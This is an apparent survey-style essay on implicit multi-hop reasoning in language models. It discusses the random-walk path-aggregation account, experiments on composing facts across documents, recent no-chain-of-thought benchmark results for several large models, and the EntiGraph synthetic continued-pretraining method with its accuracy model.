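Proposition 2.1 of the path-aggregation account starts from a model that has learned the distribution of its training text. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, models trained on the same text with the same next-token loss answered between 0% and 98% of the held-out questions, depending on the models' design and when training stopped. For Baton-Q₀, longer training on this loss made inference worse. Deriving two-hop inference therefore requires not only the next-token objective but also assumptions about where the model stores its facts, what form the bridge takes, and how training changes both.

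These limits apply when a model has to use the result of one lookup in another. Edge completion may avoid them if the model compares entity embeddings instead of following a path. The evidence on the training loss comes from one sentence template and models of at most 6.6 million parameters. Facts are combined in many forms in ordinary text, which could provide more of the training needed for the second lookup.

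For standard transformers, path aggregation could account for the layers by giving each step its own table, as in this section's second formula. One could estimate the second step's table from how often each fact appears second in a composed sentence. This version would predict the failures on held-out facts and Ye and colleagues' finding that models learn to use a fact sooner when it appears more often in that position. A looped transformer would need only one table, but it would still have to learn to recognise its own output as an entity.

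## How well the account fits models trained on ordinary text

Most experiments so far used text that researchers generated from graphs, so the text fitted the random-walk model by construction. People don't write encyclopedias or news reports by walking through a graph. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues claim only that one can view a corpus as if it came from such walks. The usefulness of that view depends on how closely real documents resemble walks, and on whether models trained on those documents make the inferences it predicts.

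### How documents differ from walks

In a random walk, each fact starts from the entity where the previous one ended, so "Spain borders Portugal" must be followed by a fact about Portugal. An encyclopedia article about Spain follows one fact about Spain with another, so its facts form a star around one entity. A ten-step walk contains nine two-step chains, but a star of ten facts that all start from Spain contains none, because no fact begins where another ends.

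If a model could also use each fact backwards, any two of the star's ten facts would form a chain through Spain, giving the star 45 chains, more than the walk has. But Zhu and colleagues found that models often fail to learn the reverse of a sentence, so an article supplies these chains only if other texts state its facts in the opposite direction.

Text also repeats some facts far more often than others, whereas the formula gives all of a node's neighbours the same transition probability. In the earlier example, country A has two neighbours in continent X and one in continent Y. When each step chooses among all neighbours with equal probability, X scores 1/3 and Y scores 1/6. If the border with the third neighbour appears in the text eight times as often as each of the others, perhaps because of a war there, a walk that follows the text's frequencies goes to that neighbour with probability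 0.8. X then drops to 0.1 and Y rises to 0.4. This version is probably closer to what a language model learns, because next-token training moves a model's predictions towards the frequencies in its text. But calculating the walk's predictions requires those frequencies as well as the graph, and nobody has either for a commercial model's corpus. Without them, the graph search entropy in the capacity law can't be calculated either.

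Ordinary text also states rules outright, as when a dictionary defines a grandfather as the father of a parent. This definition is about relations, not particular people, so it isn't an edge in the family graph and no walk through that graph can produce it. In path aggregation, a rule gets its weight only from examples, while a language model might get much of that weight from a few definitions.

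Some evidence suggests that general descriptions matter. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and her co-authors estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but almost never the answers to simple maths problems. For the maths problems, they tended to explain a method, often as a formula or as code. A document that influenced the answer to one problem also tended to influence the answers to others that needed the same method. However, the models wrote out their working, so these results are weaker evidence about implicit reasoning.

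### Chains split between documents

The facts in a chain often come from different documents. The clearest test of whether large models can combine such facts is the experiment on invented couples by Balesni and colleagues, in which accuracy without written steps was no better than chance. Throughout training, the loss on the correct answers was also almost the same as the loss on answers shuffled between questions, so the models hadn't learned even a weak preference for the right city.

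The researchers tested whether the facts were in the wrong layers by training Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in later ones, but this hardly helped. They point out that facts stored in random layers would be in the right order half the time, so the wrong order alone couldn't explain a complete failure. They then added a second loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

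Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from how the model represents the bridge, Hay. The model learns to produce Hay as the output of one fact and to receive it as the input of another, and the two representations may not match. Fu and colleagues later found such a mismatch in small looped models.

The training data may also have contained too few two-hop facts for the models to learn composition. Each bridge entity appeared in two single facts and one two-hop fact, a ratio of two-hop to single facts of 0.5, compared with 7.2 in the main experiment of Wang, Yue and colleagues. According to research that Pan and colleagues review, natural corpora often contain too few inferred facts per atomic fact for models to move from memorising to composing, though adding synthetic inferred facts can raise the ratio enough. They also report that this transition happens at different times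 for different subject areas during large-scale pretraining, so a single ratio for a whole corpus may mean little.

Another difference is how often the training text repeats. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, composition rose and then declined as the models trained on the same sentences thousands of times. Large models train on most documents only a few times, so they may never reach the decline, but they may also stop training before they can use a rare fact in a second step.

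### Why sharing a document helps

When Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same training document, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions. Accuracy could drop when unrelated text separated the facts, but the loss was always better than chance.

One proposed explanation is that the first entity comes to predict the last one directly. In a document that says Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in Showing, Russ's name is in the context when the model has to predict "Showing". Training can then strengthen the association between Russ and Showing. If the facts are in separate documents, Russ's name isn't in the context when the model predicts "Showing".

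A model could match the scores from path aggregation without following paths, by learning how often each continent appears two steps after a country. Suppose 1,000 training walks pass through country A and continue for at least two more steps. Continent X then appears two steps after A about 333 times and continent Y about 167 times, in proportion to their path probabilities of 1/3 and 1/6. The frequencies match the weighted sum for this rule, without any record of which neighbours the walks went through. If the facts were in separate documents, there would be no such co-occurrences to count.

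Counting would explain why multi-step walks worked so much better than single triples in the 2024 experiments. It doesn't explain the results of the exposure tests by Karmim and colleagues. In those tests, sentences that named the bridge didn't help, even though they also put both ends of a chain into one passage. They got the same result with a Llama-style model.

However, a model can often combine an invented first fact with a real second one, even when the two appear in separate documents. Balesni and colleagues measured this in Llama 3 8B with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions.

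If the model had combined the two facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered about 65% of the questions correctly. It succeeded in somewhat under a third of those cases. The invented person can't have appeared near the answer in any training text, so the model can't have been counting how often the two appeared together. It therefore uses a concatenated path at least some of the time.

The researchers can't explain why a real second fact makes such a difference. In preliminary tests, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases didn't account for it. The asymmetry that Ye and colleagues found between first and second facts remains a possible reason.

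### Removing the shortcuts

A correct answer to a question about real people and places isn't good evidence of composition by itself. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may answer "Yoko Ono" because many documents mention her together with the song, which researchers call a shortcut. In work that Pan and colleagues review, removing questions that models can answer this way reduced accuracy by nearly a factor of three. The same work found that models usually form an internal representation of the bridge when they compose two facts, but not when they use a shortcut.

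A shortcut between the two ends of a chain is close to what path aggregation calls a path "seen" in pretraining, because both ends occur in one text. A test set that excludes questions with such shortcuts therefore leaves out most of the seen paths and keeps the concatenated ones. If models could use only seen paths, they should fail on all the remaining questions.

Models trained on ordinary text can compose some pairs of facts, but their success varies greatly with the kind of bridge. On one test set that excludes questions whose first entity and answer may have occurred together in training, the best models composed about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but about 5% when it was a year. Countries are the subject of many sentences, and phrases such as "the capital of the country where she was born" use them as a bridge. Years are more often the last item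 in a fact. This would fit the idea that models can use a fact as the second step only if they saw it in that position during training, although countries and years differ in other ways too.

A model may also use both methods at once. Balesni and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation that found both a two-step circuit and a shortcut for the same kind of question.

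### What the largest models can do

Models have become much better at combining facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a new set of questions by linking facts through numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. In longer questions, the number identifies a US state or an award winner, and the answer is a further fact about that state or winner. The start and end of each chain have little to do with each other, so they are unlikely to occur together in training text. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

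| Model, answering immediately | Two-hop accuracy | Three-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. With reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the whole set correctly, so the questions are answerable. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is slightly less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, and put the chance of a significant overestimate at just under 10%.

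Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on four-hop questions seems too low to be explained by a fixed risk of error at each step. If the model always managed the first lookup and each further one succeeded 60% of the time, it would score 60% on two hops, 36% on three and 22% on four. Its measured scores were close to these on two and three hops but near chance on four. It seems to run out of layers for further lookups, as one would expect if the layers run only once. The comparison is rough because the types of question also change with the number of hops.

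Another experiment compared recalling several facts with using one fact to find the next. Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled numbers, such as an age and an atomic number, 89% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was such a sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the extra lookup reduced accuracy from 86% to 7%. The two sets of questions didn't use exactly the same facts, but that can hardly explain such large drops. Wang, Yue and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a small transformer, which could compare two held-out facts but not chain them.

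Having to recall facts from the model's parameters also adds to the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the question and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and over 75% of the four-hop questions. The chains were just as long, but the model could copy each link from the prompt instead of recalling it.

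Some of the measured accuracy depends on filler text. The figures in the table for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that end by counting from 1 to 300. Without the counting, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three. The extra tokens don't change the facts or the paths between them, so a random-walk model would give the same answer with or without them. A transformer runs its layers at every token, and can perhaps use the extra positions to make more attempts at each lookup.

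How familiar the facts are also matters, but the effect differs between models. On two-hop questions with better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt thinks Gemini may be unusually good at recalling award winners, who were missing from the easier set.

### Four or five hops

The newest measurements are from September 2026, when Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*. The test used 24 prompts, most of which required several steps. Each model had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 answers from each model. Astra was never worse than Sol. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three.

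Four of the prompts show what happens as a chain gets longer. Each goes from a city to the inventor its international airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and then to the element with that atomic number. The prompts differ in how they identify the city.

| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
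| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

A walk that chooses only among edges with the required relation follows each of these chains with probability 1, since every step has one correct destination. The formula therefore predicts that extra steps won't reduce accuracy, provided the model has learned the facts. Astra has surely learned where Einstein was born, yet adding that step cut its accuracy from 62% to 20%.

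Each percentage comes from asking Astra the same question 20 or 50 times, so it measures how reliably Astra answers that question, not how well it would do on 50 different ones. The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance. Subramani made up many of the questions, so those are unlikely to have been in the training data, but Astra may still have skipped a step in some questions by association.

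Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani now thinks that looping helps implicit reasoning a lot. A second run through the same layers gives the model another chance to recall a fact, and the model can pass far more information between runs than a written word could hold. The experiments with small looped models also suggest that looping helps. But OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence, and Sol and Astra differ in too many other ways for us to settle the question by comparing them. Measuring how much the loop contributes would require two large models trained on the same data, one looped and one not.

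The results rule out the strictest version of the account, in which a model can use only chains that appeared whole in its training text. Large models combine facts from separate sources, and the failures of small models on held-out entities don't carry over to all well-known entities. The results don't support the sum over paths, because each question has only one chain to its answer. A test of the sum on a large model would have to ask for a relation that several independent chains support and vary the number of chains.

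### EntiGraph

One can write the connections between facts into a model's training text instead of relying on the model to join facts from different places. Zitong Yang, Neil Band and their co-authors did this in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, first published in 2024. Their method, EntiGraph, treats a document as a graph. A language model first lists the entities in the document, then receives the document with two or three of these entities and writes about how they relate.

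GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens about 265 articles and books, which contain about 1.3 million tokens. Continuing the pretraining of Llama 3 8B on this text raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, answered without access to the originals, from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the originals alone gave 38.2%, and training on paraphrases gave 43.1%.

The paper explains the rise with a mathematical model. There are $n$ entities, and the original text states a relation from $x$ to $y$ with probability $p=\lambda/n$, independently for every ordered pair. Each entity thus has about $\lambda$ outgoing relations on average. The trained model gets right exactly the pairs that its training text states, so its accuracy is the share of all $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs stated there.

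In each round of synthetic writing, the generator picks an ordered pair $(x,y)$ at random and looks for a shortest path from $x$ to $y$ in the original graph. If it finds the path $x,z_1,\dots,z_k,y$, it writes the relation between $x$ and every later entity on the path, and the trained model memorises all these relations. If there is no path, it writes nothing.

Consider a pair $(x,y)$ that a path connects but the original text doesn't state. The generator states it when it picks $y$ as the target, and also when it picks a target beyond $y$ whose path from $x$ goes through $y$. Call the number of such targets $a_{xy}$, including $y$ itself. The chance of learning the pair in any one round is $a_{xy}/(n(n-1))$, so the chance that the model still doesn't know it after $t$ rounds is

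$$\left(1-\frac{a_{xy}}{n(n-1)}\right)^t.$$

Let $C$ be the share of ordered pairs that are connected but unstated, and $\mu_k$ the fraction of those pairs for which $a_{xy}=k$. The expected accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t=p+C\left(1-\sum_k\mu_k\Big(1-\frac{k}{n(n-1)}\Big)^t\right).$$

For example, in a chain A, B, C, D with relations only from each entity to the next, the text states three of the 12 ordered pairs, so accuracy starts at 25%. The pairs left to learn are A–C, A–D and B–D. The generator states A–C if it picks either A–C or A–D, but only one choice leads to A–D and only one leads to B–D. Expected accuracy is 28% after one round and 43% after 12. It cannot exceed 50%, because no path leads backwards.

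In a large graph, the curve has three phases. Accuracy first grows in proportion to the amount of synthetic text. Once the pairs that lie on many paths have appeared, the rest appear slowly, and for a while each doubling of the text adds a similar amount of accuracy. Finally, the curve levels off at about $p+C$. With $\lambda=2$, a random entity has about an 80% chance of leading to a large part of the graph and the same chance of being reachable from a large part of it, so the ceiling is about $0.8^2$, or 64%.

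The researchers fitted a curve of this form to the measured accuracy, and it matched closely. This supports the theory only moderately. A sum of exponentials with adjustable weights can match almost any curve that rises quickly and then slows down. Accuracy was also still rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text at 455 million tokens, so the experiment never reached the predicted ceiling. Multiple-choice accuracy also differs from the share of known pairs, since guessing alone would score about 25%.

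### Who makes the inference

In the EntiGraph theory, the generator follows the paths while it writes, and the trained model memorises the results without inferring anything. The theory therefore predicts better answers about distant entities even from a model that can't combine two facts. The theory also uses only one shortest path per pair of entities, whereas path aggregation adds up all the paths that follow a rule.

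The real gains could have several sources. GPT-4 Turbo was given the document when it wrote about two entities, so it could state relations that the document only implies. It could also have added its own knowledge, but that can't explain all of the gains, since GPT-4 answered only about 51% of the questions without the documents, less than the much smaller Llama model after training. Many of the questions may also concern facts that the articles state directly. For those, the synthetic text may help mainly by repeating the facts in different contexts, which makes them easier to recall. Paraphrases provide some of this benefit, but text about a pair of entities also presents each fact in relation to another entity.

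A gain from such text is therefore weak evidence that the trained model aggregates paths, as is a gain from the narratives of Jiang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote out the reasoning. Researchers could test this by filtering the synthetic passages. Suppose a document links A to B and B to C. They would remove every passage that mentions both A and C, replace the removed text with an equal amount about neighbouring pairs, and keep all other passages about A and B or about B and C. If the trained model could still answer questions about A and C without writing out its steps, it would have made the inference itself. The EntiGraph theory predicts that it would fail, while path aggregation over the graph predicts that it would succeed. The result may depend on how much the model already knows about B, since large models can make such inferences for some real facts but not for pairs of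 newly learned ones.
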